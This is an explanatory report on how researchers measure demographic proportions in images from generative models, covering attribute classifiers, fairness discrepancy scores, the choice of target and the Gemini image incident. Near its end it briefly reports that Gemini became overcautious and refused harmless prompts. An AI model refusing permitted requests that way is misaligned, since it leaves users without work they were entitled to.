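# Measuring group proportions in the output of generative models with attribute classifiers

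## What is measured, and why a classifier is needed

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new images, text or sound resembling the examples they learned from. When such a model generates many images of people, some proportion of those people will look female or male, young or old. Researchers and auditors measure these proportions and compare them with the ones they consider right. If the two match, they often call the model fair.

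Generative models can produce some groups much more often than others. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited eight text-to-image models. Four generated mostly male faces, with male shares from about 60% to over 90%, two generated over 80% female faces, and two were near balance. Measuring these shares requires assigning each generated face to a group. With thousands of faces to label, evaluators usually use another model, an attribute classifier, and calculate the proportions from its labels.

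### Generators, groups and the criterion

Much of the early work on group proportions used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained together. The first turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into an image, and the second is trained to distinguish those images from photographs. The first is trained to produce images that the second cannot distinguish from photographs. After training, users keep only the first network, which produces a new image from each new noise vector. Artificial faces are the most common use of GANs, according to *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024).

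A diffusion model learns to remove noise that researchers have added to images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. A text-to-image model produces an image to fit a written prompt, such as "a photo of a person". Stable Diffusion, which is often the subject of these measurements, is a diffusion model guided by such a prompt. This report calls any of these models a "generator" when it is the model under evaluation. The differences in how they work hardly matter for counting, since anyone with access can draw as many samples as they like from any of them.

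A sensitive attribute is the property that defines the groups, usually gender, race or age, as far as a viewer can perceive it in an image. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the property is sensitive. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured black hair as well as gender, and tested part of their method on pictures of cats and dogs.

The group-proportion criterion requires groups to appear among the generated samples in target proportions. In its most common form, which Teo and colleagues use, a generator is fair with respect to gender if it produces male and female samples with equal probability. Papers have described this idea in different terms. *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021) asked for examples of different groups "at an equal rate", and *RepFair-GAN* (2022) called much the same thing "representational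 fairness". In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) knew of no standard terminology, so they coined "equalized generative odds" for equal shares and "matching generative odds" for shares that copy those of a target distribution, such as a collection of real photographs.

Measuring group proportions in generated output is a different problem from measuring fairness in classification, where most of the formal definitions come from. A hiring algorithm receives applicants who already have a gender, so an evaluator can check whether its decisions depend on it. A generative model usually has no existing person as its input. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Should Be Generated?* that a character invented by a language model has no true demographic identity, so no single output can be wrong, only the distribution over many outputs. The exception is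 a model that works from a picture of an existing subject, such as one that sharpens blurred photographs. Each of its outputs does have a right answer, so *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) requires the group of the output to match the group of the input.

### Why the samples have no labels

A generator of faces typically learns from images alone. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) stress that attributes such as age and gender are unknown during training and are used only in evaluation. The noise vector has no entry labeled "gender" for an evaluator to read. A prompt such as "a person" doesn't specify gender either, and prompts that leave it open are the ones of interest here.

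Teo and colleagues give several reasons why earlier work did not use a generator that takes the group as an input, which would give every image a label. Large labelled training sets are scarce. A request for one group does not guarantee a picture of it, so the images and their labels can be unreliable. The number of conditions also grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so three two-valued attributes make eight combinations. A more basic problem is that an evaluator who asks for a woman and receives one learns only that the generator follows requests, not whom it depicts when no group is specified.

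People can do the labelling, and Teo and colleagues used human labels to check classifiers. They generated images with two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and with Stable Diffusion, and posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four people judged each image, with "unidentifiable" as one possible answer, and the majority answer became the label. They judged gender and black hair in the GAN faces, and gender in the Stable Diffusion images. All four agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images. The researchers discarded the few images labelled unidentifiable, which left about 9,000 labelled images for each GAN and about 2,000 for Stable Diffusion.

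Hand-labelling works, at least for attributes this easy to see, but it takes a lot of labour. With four judges per image, labelling 9,000 images takes about 36,000 judgements for one attribute of one generator, and the judges have to start again when the developers release a new version. Choi and colleagues compared several training methods at several dataset sizes, and evaluated each trained model on ten sets of 10,000 images. At four judges per image, a single model would have taken 400,000 judgements.

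Audits of text-to-image models run into the same wall, because every prompt needs its own sample. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, sent 150 prompts to each of three models and collected 100 images per prompt, which comes to 45,000 images. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, assign each one an apparent race. They also tabulate nine earlier audits. The three that involved manual classification range from 18 prompts with 20 images each to 14 prompts with 300 each, so between 360 and 4,200 images in all. The largest automated one, by AlDahoul and colleagues, used 40 prompts with 10,000 images each. (Some of the automated audits were small too, so labour is not the only thing that limits size.)

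A classifier makes labeling fast and inexpensive. On one consumer graphics card, Teo and colleagues needed about 136 seconds to estimate a proportion from 12,000 face images of 128 by 128 pixels. But the classifier still depends on human labels for its training, and it inherits any flaws in them. The usual training set for face classifiers is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

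### The measurement on ten faces

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a face generator depicts women and men equally often. The target is then 0.5 for each group.

1. **Sample.** The evaluator draws ten noise vectors, or submits the same prompt ten times, and keeps every image that comes out.
2. **Classify.** The attribute classifier assigns each image to "female" or "male".
3. **Count.** It has assigned eight images to "male" and two to "female", so the measured proportions are 0.8 and 0.2.
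4. **Compare.** Each proportion lies 0.3 away from its target. Evaluators usually condense such gaps into one number, most often the fairness discrepancy, which is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of proportions.

When Choi and colleagues trained a GAN called BigGAN on CelebA, their classifier labelled 67% of a set of sample faces female and 33% male. They then trained another version with more weight on under-represented images, and the classifier labelled 52 of its 100 sample faces female and 48 male.

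With a text-to-image model, the measured proportion depends on both the generator and the prompt. Teo and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo with the face of" and varied only the words that followed. By their human labels, the female share was 0.186 for "an individual" and 0.548 for "a person". Neither number alone is Stable Diffusion's gender proportion, and a score reported without its prompts is hard to interpret.

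### Hard labels and soft outputs

For each image, most attribute classifiers compute a probability for every group, say 0.6 for male and 0.4 for female. Group proportions can be calculated from these probabilities, called the soft output, or from the hard label, which is the group with the highest probability, here "male". The hard label discards how close the probabilities were.

Counting hard labels and averaging probabilities can give different results. Suppose the classifier in the ten-face example gives six faces a probability of 0.95 of being male, two faces 0.60 and the last two 0.10. Counting hard labels gives eight males, a proportion of 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives (6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.71. The average is the better guide only if the probabilities match actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 60% of the faces with a probability of 0.60 are male.

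Choi and colleagues wrote their formula in terms of probabilities, but in their experiments they applied a threshold of 0.5, which turns the classifier's outputs into hard labels. Teo and colleagues also count hard labels. Some standard corrections therefore don't change the count. For example, temperature scaling is a common technique for making a classifier's probabilities better match how often it is right, but it doesn't change which group has the highest probability. Teo and colleagues tried it and found the count unchanged.

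### True proportion, measured proportion and the confusion matrix

The measured proportion, p̂, is the share of generated samples that the classifier assigns to the group. The evaluator wants to know the true proportion, p*, which is the share that actually belongs to the group. Because the generated faces don't show real people, p* is in practice the share that careful human labelling would find, so it describes how people perceive the images. Teo and colleagues treat p* as a fixed property of the generator, since a generator can produce images without limit, and they take the share among their thousands of hand-labelled images as a close approximation to it. The measured proportion, in contrast, varies a little from one batch of samples to the next.

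It can also be wrong on average, because classifiers make mistakes. A confusion matrix records which mistakes. To build one, an evaluator runs the classifier on images whose group is already known and tabulates the true group against the classifier's answer. One of Teo and colleagues' classifiers, a small image network called ResNet-18, was right about 94.7% of female faces and 98.3% of male faces in a test on real photographs. On 1,000 faces of each group, those rates would give:

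| True group | Classifier answers "female" | Classifier answers "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 947 | 53 |
| Male | 17 | 983 |

The diagonal entries, 947 and 983, are the counts of correct classifications. Dividing each by its row total gives the per-class accuracies, α₀ = 0.947 for the female group and α₁ = 0.983 for the male group. With two groups, these accuracies determine all the rates in the matrix, because each group's error rate is 1 minus its accuracy. With three groups, the matrix has nine entries and the per-class accuracies are not enough, because they show how often the classifier misclassifies members of a group but not which groups it assigns them to.

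The two accuracies average about 97%, but the classifier mislabels female faces about three times as often as male ones. On the hand-labelled StyleGAN2 faces, it measured a female share of 0.610, while the human judges had found 0.642.

### Two things called fairness

Everything so far concerns how many people of each group a generator depicts. Other measures assess how well it depicts them, and the best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An evaluator passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network built to recognise objects, and records the activity of a late layer, which condenses each image into a long list of numbers. Each list is treated as a point, so each set of images forms a cloud of points. FID is a distance between the two clouds, computed from their means (their centres) and their covariances (how they spread out). A lower FID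 is better. FID can be computed only for sets of images, not for a single image.

FID uses no group labels, but group proportions still affect it. If the real photographs are mostly of women, a generator that reproduces the imbalance gets a lower (better) FID than one that corrects it. Choi and colleagues therefore computed FID against a version of CelebA with equal numbers of women and men.

Teo and colleagues note that "fairness" in generative models commonly means either equal representation or equal generative quality, and they choose equal representation because it is more widely used. Under equal quality, a generator is fair if its images of each group are about as good as its images of every other group. Vérine and colleagues formalize this by measuring the distance between the generated and real distributions for each group and requiring those distances to be nearly the same. *FairGen*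 (2026), which concerns synthetic medical images, computes an FID for every demographic subgroup and reports the variance across subgroups. For skin images, its method cut that variance from 862.2 with Stable Diffusion to 317.3. The standard deviation therefore fell from about 29 FID points to about 18, a clear improvement but still far from equal quality. Low variance alone also doesn't show that the images are good, since a generator that draws every group equally badly has low variance too.

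The classifier score measures only equal representation. If a generator produces five men with distinct, lifelike faces and five women who all have the same slightly blurred face, the classifier counts five men and five women, and the generator gets a perfect score. Vérine and colleagues make the same criticism of the classifier-based metrics of Teo and colleagues, which they think measure only proportions. Vérine and colleagues still needed a gender classifier for their own test of equal quality on faces. They used its predictions to sort the images into groups, then compared each group with real faces using the list of numbers to which the classifier reduces each image.

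## Choosing the groups and the target proportions

A measured proportion becomes a fairness score only when an evaluator compares it with a target, and evaluators can disagree about which target to use. Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. The target could be women's share of such jobs (33.0%), their share of residents (49.8%), or an equal split (50%). All six models far exceed all three targets, so the choice changes only the size of the gap. But a model that made 35% of its chief executives women would nearly match their share of the jobs and fall well short of their share of the population.

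Most evaluators take their target from a rule of equal shares, a dataset of real images, or official statistics.

### Equal shares

With K groups, an equal-shares target gives each group a proportion of 1/K. It needs no outside data, works for any prompt, and keeps past discrimination out of the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that rewrites a user's prompt so that the images approach a target the user picked. For prompts such as "a smiling person", for which nobody collects statistics, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types, about 16.7% each.

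Equal shares depend on how the evaluator divides people into groups. If the groups are White, Black and Asian, each should get a third of the images. If the evaluator splits "Asian" into "South Asian" and "East Asian", each of the four groups should get a quarter, so the total target for Asian people rises from a third to a half. Zheng and colleagues raise this problem and add that giving categories equal shares does not give individual people equal weight. If a group with 2% of the population gets 25% of the images, each of its members counts for far more than a member of a large group. For women and men, the two kinds of equality nearly coincide, which may be why 50/50 looks so natural for gender.

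### The proportions of a reference dataset

An evaluator can instead take the target proportions from a collection of real images, usually the generator's training set. The evaluation then tests only whether training or sampling changed those proportions.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, tested whether the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA preserves the racial proportions of its training data. Paid annotators labelled 1,000 photographs from FFHQ, a training set of 70,000 faces from Flickr. They judged 69% of the people white, 4% Black and 27% neither. A generator trained on FFHQ preserved the ratio of Black to white faces to within sampling error, as did three others that the researchers trained on sets with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces.

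The same comparison did reveal a problem with truncation, which users often apply to get cleaner images. Truncation keeps the generator's inputs close to their average, which also makes the images less varied. At a strong setting, it reduced the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator from 4% to 0%. With a mostly Black training set, it reduced the share of white faces instead. An evaluator who used equal shares as the target would have seen a large imbalance at every setting and could not have told how much of it came from the training photographs.

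Text-to-image models can generate groups in different proportions from those in their training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a survey of fairness research, cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training images.

A training set is a weak standard of fairness, though. FFHQ reflects who posted photographs on Flickr, and a generator that matches its proportions gets a perfect score with 4% Black faces. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a better reference dataset. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by gender, age and race. But the dataset is then only a convenient way to state an equal-shares target, so the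 arguments about equal shares apply to it.

### Population and occupation statistics

The third source is official figures. Mucher and colleagues compared the output of three text-to-image models with US Census data. They used the total variation distance, which is the proportion of images that would have to change group for the shares to match. The two models closest to the census, Flux Schnell and Imagen-4 Fast, averaged 0.310 and 0.312, so nearly a third of their images would have had to change group. The researchers acknowledge that using this score means assuming the census distribution is the desired one.

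One argument for basing the target proportions on real-world statistics is that pictures affect what people believe. Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which images changed people's ideas of how common a group is in real life. A generator that matched the statistics would at least not mislead anyone about the current proportions.

The main argument against using occupation statistics as targets is that they reproduce the labour market's imbalances. In 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 74.1% of flight attendants and 7.0% of aircraft pilots and flight engineers. A generator that met the target for pilots would depict about one pilot in 14 as a woman, and an evaluator using that target would have to call the result fair.

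Zheng and colleagues distinguish the people who live in a place from the people who currently hold a job there. They argue that workforce figures result from training, hiring and discrimination, and that a character can depict the work accurately without reproducing that result. They would compare invented chief executives, nurses and pilots with the resident population, unless the user's stated purpose is to simulate a workforce or reconstruct a period. This assumes that a prompt naming a country calls for a picture of its public. They admit that others may reject this assumption, and someone who wants a realistic picture of an airline cockpit could reasonably do so.

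The official figures needed to set target proportions are often missing or don't match the classifier's categories. Zheng and colleagues studied 12 places and found usable official data on religion for 11, on sexual orientation for six and on race or ethnicity for only five. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no demographic breakdown for the roughly 40,000 US air traffic controllers. For taxi drivers, its percentages for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers add up to 122, because it counts Hispanic people within the racial groups as well as separately. Those percentages can't be compared directly with the output of a classifier that gives each face one label.

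Nizam and Davis ran into a related mismatch between race and skin tone. Their system gets occupation statistics by race from a language model, but they measure skin tone because they don't think race can be read reliably from a face. Race and skin tone don't correspond one to one, so the researchers could compute a distance only for targets stated in skin tones. For the other targets, they report whether the images moved in the expected direction.

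### One generator under two targets

Jung and colleagues show that a generator's result can depend on the target. They used the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early electronic computer whose six original programmers were women. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 as released and with FairDiffusion, a method that steers it towards gender balance. They scored both versions against two targets, equal shares and the gender mix in the top 100 Google Images results for the same words, where a lower score is better.

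| Generator | Distance from equal shares | Distance from Google Images results |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

With FairDiffusion, the generator nearly meets the equal-shares target but clearly misses the historical one. Under the paper's formula, the score for a single two-valued attribute is twice the gap between the generated and target shares of women, so the gap is about 1.5 percentage points for the equal-shares target and about 16 for the historical target.

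Those numbers also cast doubt on the target. Jung and colleagues describe the search results as a women-only reference, but a balanced generator would score about 1.0 against such a reference, not 0.32. The scores imply that the reference was roughly two-thirds women. Measured against the actual history, the generator did considerably worse than the table suggests.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of changing the target on a larger scale. They scored 51,840 generated texts against population shares and then against equal shares, keeping everything else fixed. Their score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For GPT-5.6, the average score fell only slightly, from 0.561 to 0.493, but the typical comparison, for one attribute of one role in one place, changed by 0.355. Some scores rose and others fell, so the changes mostly cancelled out in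 the average. At tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the comparisons changed category when the target changed.

Smith and colleagues reviewed text-to-image papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that audits mostly don't defend their choice of target. They write that papers on one family of automated audits, which compare prompts and images as lists of numbers, declare demographic parity (equal shares) "without a well-justified target". They judge precise ideals to be "largely undefended" across the literature, and they apply this criticism to real-world statistics as well as to a uniform gender split. They ask authors to explain why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it.

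They also want authors to state how close the measured proportions must be to the target. Without such a tolerance, an audit can rank generators but can't pass or fail them. The survey cites an analysis by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce statistics. Its clearest examples of papers with a full decision rule are *INFELM* (2025), an audit framework that can take official statistics as its target, and *Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* (2024).

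### How the result depends on where the groups are drawn

Splitting the "Asian" group in two changed the equal-shares target. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues proved a stronger result of this kind for systems that rebuild a sharp photograph from a degraded one. One such system, PULSE, had turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man.

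Let x* be the original image, y the degraded version that the system receives, x̂ the reconstruction, and c₁, c₂ and so on the groups. The paper defines three criteria:

- **Representation demographic parity (RDP):** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ) is the same for every group. Members of each group have the same chance of coming out as members of their own group.
- **Proportional representation (PR):** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ) for every group. The output has the same mix as the input.
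- **Conditional proportional representation (CPR):** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) for every group and every y. The mix matches even among people whose pictures degrade to the same y.

PR is the group-proportion criterion with the system's users as the reference. CPR implies PR, because averaging CPR over all values of y gives PR.

RDP and PR conflict whenever one group is a majority and the system can't always tell its members from others. Suppose the majority is 80% of the input and members of every group stay in that group at the same rate r < 1. The majority then loses 80% × (1 − r) of the total to other groups and gains at most 20% × (1 − r), so its share shrinks and PR fails.

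The paper's experiment with cats and dogs shows the conflict numerically. The test set had images of 125 cats and 500 dogs, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, and the generator had been trained on the same 20/80 mix. The experiment compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which picks at random among the images that could have produced y, in proportion to their probability.

| Method | Cats rebuilt as dogs | Dogs rebuilt as cats | Cats in the output (20% in the input) |
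|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 5% |
| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 18% |

Posterior sampling comes close to PR, but it gets 56% of cats wrong and only 12% of dogs, so it is far from RDP.

Whether a system satisfies RDP can depend on how the evaluator groups people. Suppose a system reconstructs 90% of White faces as White and 90% of Asian faces as Asian. Some of those Asian faces will have changed from East Asian to South Asian or the reverse, because the two can't always be distinguished in a blurred image. If the evaluator now treats East Asian and South Asian people as separate groups, their rates fall below 90% while the White rate stays the same, so the system no longer satisfies RDP. Jalal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can satisfy RDP under both groupings when the degraded images don't fully distinguish the subgroups. To satisfy it under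 every possible grouping, a system would have to reconstruct every image perfectly.

Equal shares can't hold for two groupings like these at the same time, but CPR can. Posterior sampling satisfies CPR for all groupings at once, without knowing what they are, and is the only algorithm that does. Similarly, if an ordinary generator reproduced its reference distribution exactly, its proportions would match the reference for any choice of groups.

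Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that this robustness has drawbacks. With two groups, the minority always has the higher error rate. Treating individuals equally also means representing groups in proportion to their size, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

Annotator agreement also limits the choice of groups. FairFace has seven racial categories, but Maluleke and colleagues merged them into Black, white and neither, because their annotators confused Black and white faces least often. The merger made the labels more consistent, but the researchers could then draw no conclusions about East Asian faces, for example. The dispute over what such labels mean belongs with the choice of classifier.

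### Single attributes and their combinations

Evaluators who care about gender and age can set a target for each attribute separately, which is a marginal criterion, or for every combination, which is an intersectional one. The marginal version is much weaker. Consider a generator that produces only young women and older men, in equal numbers:

| | Young | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
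| Men | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both sets of totals are exactly 50/50, yet the generator never depicts an older woman or a young man.

Jung and colleagues use a measure called multi-group proportional representation (MPR), which lets the evaluator choose how many attributes to combine. The score is based on the combination on which the generated images differ most from the reference. If the reference has equal shares, the generator in the table gets the best possible score, 0, when the evaluator considers one attribute at a time. It scores 1.0, the sum of the four gaps of 0.25, when the evaluator considers pairs.

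Real methods for balancing generators show the same weakness. Jung and colleagues used FairDiffusion to balance gender only. Averaged over a set of occupations, it cut the MPR score for gender by 77%, but the score for gender, age and race by only 30%. ITI-GEN, which they applied to all three attributes, cut the two scores by 89% and 77%.

Checking every combination soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. Jung and colleagues cite a case with 27 attributes and over seven billion combinations, which would require about as many images as there are people on Earth. Limiting MPR to pairs or triples of attributes keeps the problem manageable, but it can miss gaps that appear only in larger combinations.

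Combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, also need their own targets, and separate statistics for each attribute don't provide them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table lists school bus drivers as 51.8% women and 27.1% Black. Based on these figures alone, the proportion who are Black women could be anything from zero to 27.1%.

### Each prompt or all prompts together

Pooling images from different prompts can hide an imbalance in the same way. If a generator depicts every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, and the evaluator samples 100 images of each, the pooled result is 50/50 even though each prompt is as far from equal shares as possible. Scoring each prompt separately and then averaging the distances prevents the two errors from cancelling.

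Pooling is appropriate when only the total matters, as it may for someone generating faces to train another system. But the pooled figure is close to useless for detecting stereotyping, since a generator can meet the overall target while showing each job as only one gender.

*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image model, gives both overall distributions and the percentage of prompts whose images all fall into one category of perceived gender, age or skin tone. This percentage would catch a model that shows all nurses as women and all engineers as men, but not a prompt that yields 99 women and one man. It also depends on the number of images per prompt. Even a generator that is equally likely to show a woman or a man will produce four images of the same gender one time in eight.

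The evaluator must also decide which prompts to include. *Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* judges a generator only on prompts that give no hint of the attribute being measured, and suggests that a language model could check for such hints. Even neutral prompts can produce different proportions, as "an individual" and "a person" did with Stable Diffusion. *Position* (2026), a paper on how fairness evaluation fails for generative models, cites the same effect for "a person" and "one person" in two other image models. It warns that two evaluations of the same generator can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

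### When the prompt determines the target

A system that applies one idea of balance to every prompt can depict historical groups inaccurately, as Google's Gemini app did in February 2024. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, reported that users who requested Nazi-era German soldiers got a racially diverse group, and that requests for the US Founding Fathers produced people who were not white. Amid widespread criticism, Google suspended the generation of images of people three weeks after adding image generation to the app (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

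Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users all over the world who ask for football players probably don't want just one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Those included prompts that specify a group, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", or a particular historical or cultural setting.

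The diverse soldiers would have improved a group-proportion score that had equal shares as its target, even if the classifier had labelled every face correctly and the arithmetic had been right. The error was in the target, because equal shares suited football players but not the German army of the 1940s. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) makes the general point that judging a model by the diversity of its output ignores whether that output fits the input.

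Jung and colleagues propose a separate reference distribution for each prompt. Their example is "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", where a fair score shouldn't penalise a generator for showing no women, because it was a men's tournament. This solves the problem in principle, but someone still has to supply the reference for each prompt, and the ENIAC case shows that a search engine can easily return a poor one. For most prompts, such as "someone walking a dog", no historical fact determines the correct mix.

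The second fault Raghavan described was that Gemini had become overcautious and refused some harmless prompts. A refusal produces no image, so an evaluator who counts only images would miss this fault, whatever the target proportions.

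## Computing the distance from the target

Choi and colleagues introduced the fairness discrepancy (FD), the usual score for the gap between the target's proportions and the generator's. With two groups, the proportions are easy to compare directly, but a single number helps with seven racial groups, or with two groups across 40 prompts.

### From classifier outputs to a distance

Here x is an image and u is the group it belongs to. The attribute classifier gives p(u|x), the probability of each group given the image. The evaluator wants p(u), the share of each group in the generator's output. Choi and colleagues derive p(u) from p(u|x) in a few steps.

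1. The generator produces image x with probability p_θ(x), where θ stands for its trained parameters. The probability of getting image x together with group u is p(u|x) · p_θ(x).
2. Adding this up over every possible image removes x and leaves the group's share: p_θ(u) = ∫ p(u|x) p_θ(x) dx.
3. That integral is the average of p(u|x) over generated images. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the evaluator draws some thousands of samples, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs.
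4. The same average over a reference dataset gives the target shares, p_ref(u).
5. FD is the Euclidean distance, also known as the L2 distance, between the two lists:

FD = √( Σ (p_ref(u) − p_θ(u))² ), with the sum running over the groups.

If the classifier gives hard labels, every p(u|x) is 0 or 1, and the average in step 3 is the fraction of samples labeled u.

Suppose 90% of a generator's faces are female and the target is equal shares. Each group's share is 0.4 away from its target, so FD = √(0.4² + 0.4²) = √0.32 ≈ 0.566. With two groups, the gaps are always the same size because the shares sum to 1, so FD is √2 times that gap. The ten faces in the first section, eight male and two female, have an FD of 0.424. The two sets of sample faces from BigGAN, with 67% and 52% women, have FDs of 0.240 and 0.028.

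FD doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented. For example, a generator with 90% women and one with 90% men both score 0.566. A paper that reports only FD leaves out the group proportions, which are more useful and would take up hardly any more space.

### A reference set or a fixed target

In the original definition, the target is the group proportions measured by the classifier in the reference dataset. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo and Cheung, 2021) replaces these with fixed equal shares, 1/K for each of K groups, and presents the result as the measure of Choi and colleagues. The fixed form has since become common. Teo and colleagues measure distance from a uniform distribution, as does *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026), whose method steers diffusion models towards chosen proportions.

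When the reference set has equal numbers of each group, as it did for Choi and colleagues, both forms have the same target but can still give different scores. The classifier whose confusion matrix appears in the first section would label 48.2% of a balanced set of faces as women. A balanced generator would therefore get an FD of 0.025 under the fixed form and 0 under the original form, provided the classifier has the same error rates on photographs as on generated faces.

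The fixed form still makes results easier to compare, because two papers that use it with the same groups measure distance from the same point. Papers that use different reference sets measure from different points, even if they all call the result FD.

Some papers use the abbreviation FD for a different measure. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026), it stands for "Feature Distance", which measures how far a debiased image has moved from the original. A low value means that the method preserved the original image. The paper uses a separate score, Bias-O, for imbalance between groups.

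### Why raw scores need normalising

When the target is equal shares, FD is largest if the generator puts every image in one group. That group's gap is 1 − 1/K, and each of the other K − 1 gaps is 1/K. The squared gaps add up to (1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K², which simplifies to 1 − 1/K. The maximum FD is therefore √(1 − 1/K), which is 0.707 for two groups, 0.816 for three, 0.866 for four and 0.968 for sixteen.

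A raw FD of 0.6 is thus close to the worst case for gender but further from it for race. Teo and Cheung propose dividing each score by its maximum, so that scores range from 0 to 1. The 90/10 generator then scores 0.566 / 0.707 = 0.8. For two groups and an equal target, the normalised score is the difference between the two groups' shares, which makes it much easier to interpret than the raw score.

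Papers still report raw scores for different attributes side by side. d'Audiffret and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on occupation prompts, with and without their method, and report that the method reduces FD to about 0.20 for gender, age and race. They don't normalise these scores, so the table below gives normalised values. It assumes two gender groups, three age groups and four racial groups, the division that *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses for the same generator.

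| Attribute | Maximum FD | FD, original generator | Share of maximum | FD with Debias Anything | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.707 | 0.564 | 80% | 0.200 | 28% |
| Age | 0.816 | 0.752 | 92% | 0.206 | 25% |
| Race | 0.866 | 0.558 | 64% | 0.195 | 23% |

The original generator looks about equally unbalanced on gender and race in the raw scores, but clearly worse on gender after normalising. The three scores of about 0.20 also differ slightly after normalising, with gender again the worst. Normalising doesn't change comparisons between methods on a single attribute, because it divides every score in the column by the same number.

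The formula for the maximum FD used in normalising holds only when the target gives every group an equal share. If the target for aircraft pilots is the labour-market split of 7% women and 93% men, a generator that draws only men has an FD of 0.099, and one that draws only women has an FD of 1.315. With unequal shares, FD is largest when every image falls in the group with the smallest target share, so the evaluator has to calculate the maximum separately for each target.

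A normalised score can also be low even when a group is missing. If a generator never depicts one of K groups and divides its images equally among the rest, its normalised FD is 1/(K − 1). With seven racial groups, omitting one gives a score of 0.167, about the same as a gender split of 58 to 42. The score is low because the gap for a missing group can't be larger than the group's target share, which is small when there are many groups. An evaluator who cares about erasure should look at the smallest ratio of generated share to target share, which falls to 0 when a group disappears.

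### The experiment that introduced the measure

Choi and colleagues devised FD to test a training method. They wanted to know whether a large, unbalanced training set and a smaller, balanced one could together produce a balanced generator, without anyone labelling faces for the generator's training. Their experiment was small by current standards, using a BigGAN that produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels, but it set the pattern for later work on balancing generators.

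They divided CelebA into a balanced reference set and a biased set, in three versions. The biased set was 90% women in the first version and 80% women in the second. In the third, it had four groups: women without black hair (43.7%), women with black hair (6.3%), men without black hair (41.5%) and men with black hair (8.5%). Women and men each made up half of this set, so the imbalance was in hair colour, not gender. The reference set was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the size of the biased set.

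The method first trains a classifier to distinguish the reference set from the biased set. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that image x came from the reference set, then c(x) / (1 − c(x)), times a constant for the sizes of the sets, estimates how common such an image is in the reference set relative to the biased set. The generator's training then weights each biased image by that ratio. Men's faces are rarer in the biased set than in the reference set, so they get more weight on average, even though the classifier was trained without gender labels.

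The evaluation's attribute classifier, a variant of ResNet-18, correctly classified about 98% of held-out photographs with two groups and about 88% with four. The researchers used ten sets of 10,000 samples to compare their method with a BigGAN that gave every training image equal weight and a conditional BigGAN that was also told which of the two training sets each image came from. A third alternative, training on the reference set alone, produced no recognisable faces. The table gives the average reduction in FD over all sizes of reference set.

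| Biased training set | Reduction compared with equal weights | Reduction compared with the conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Four groups, gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

The method helped most where the imbalance was greatest. With four groups, the simpler conditional model provided most of the same benefit, and the scoring classifier misclassified about one face in eight.

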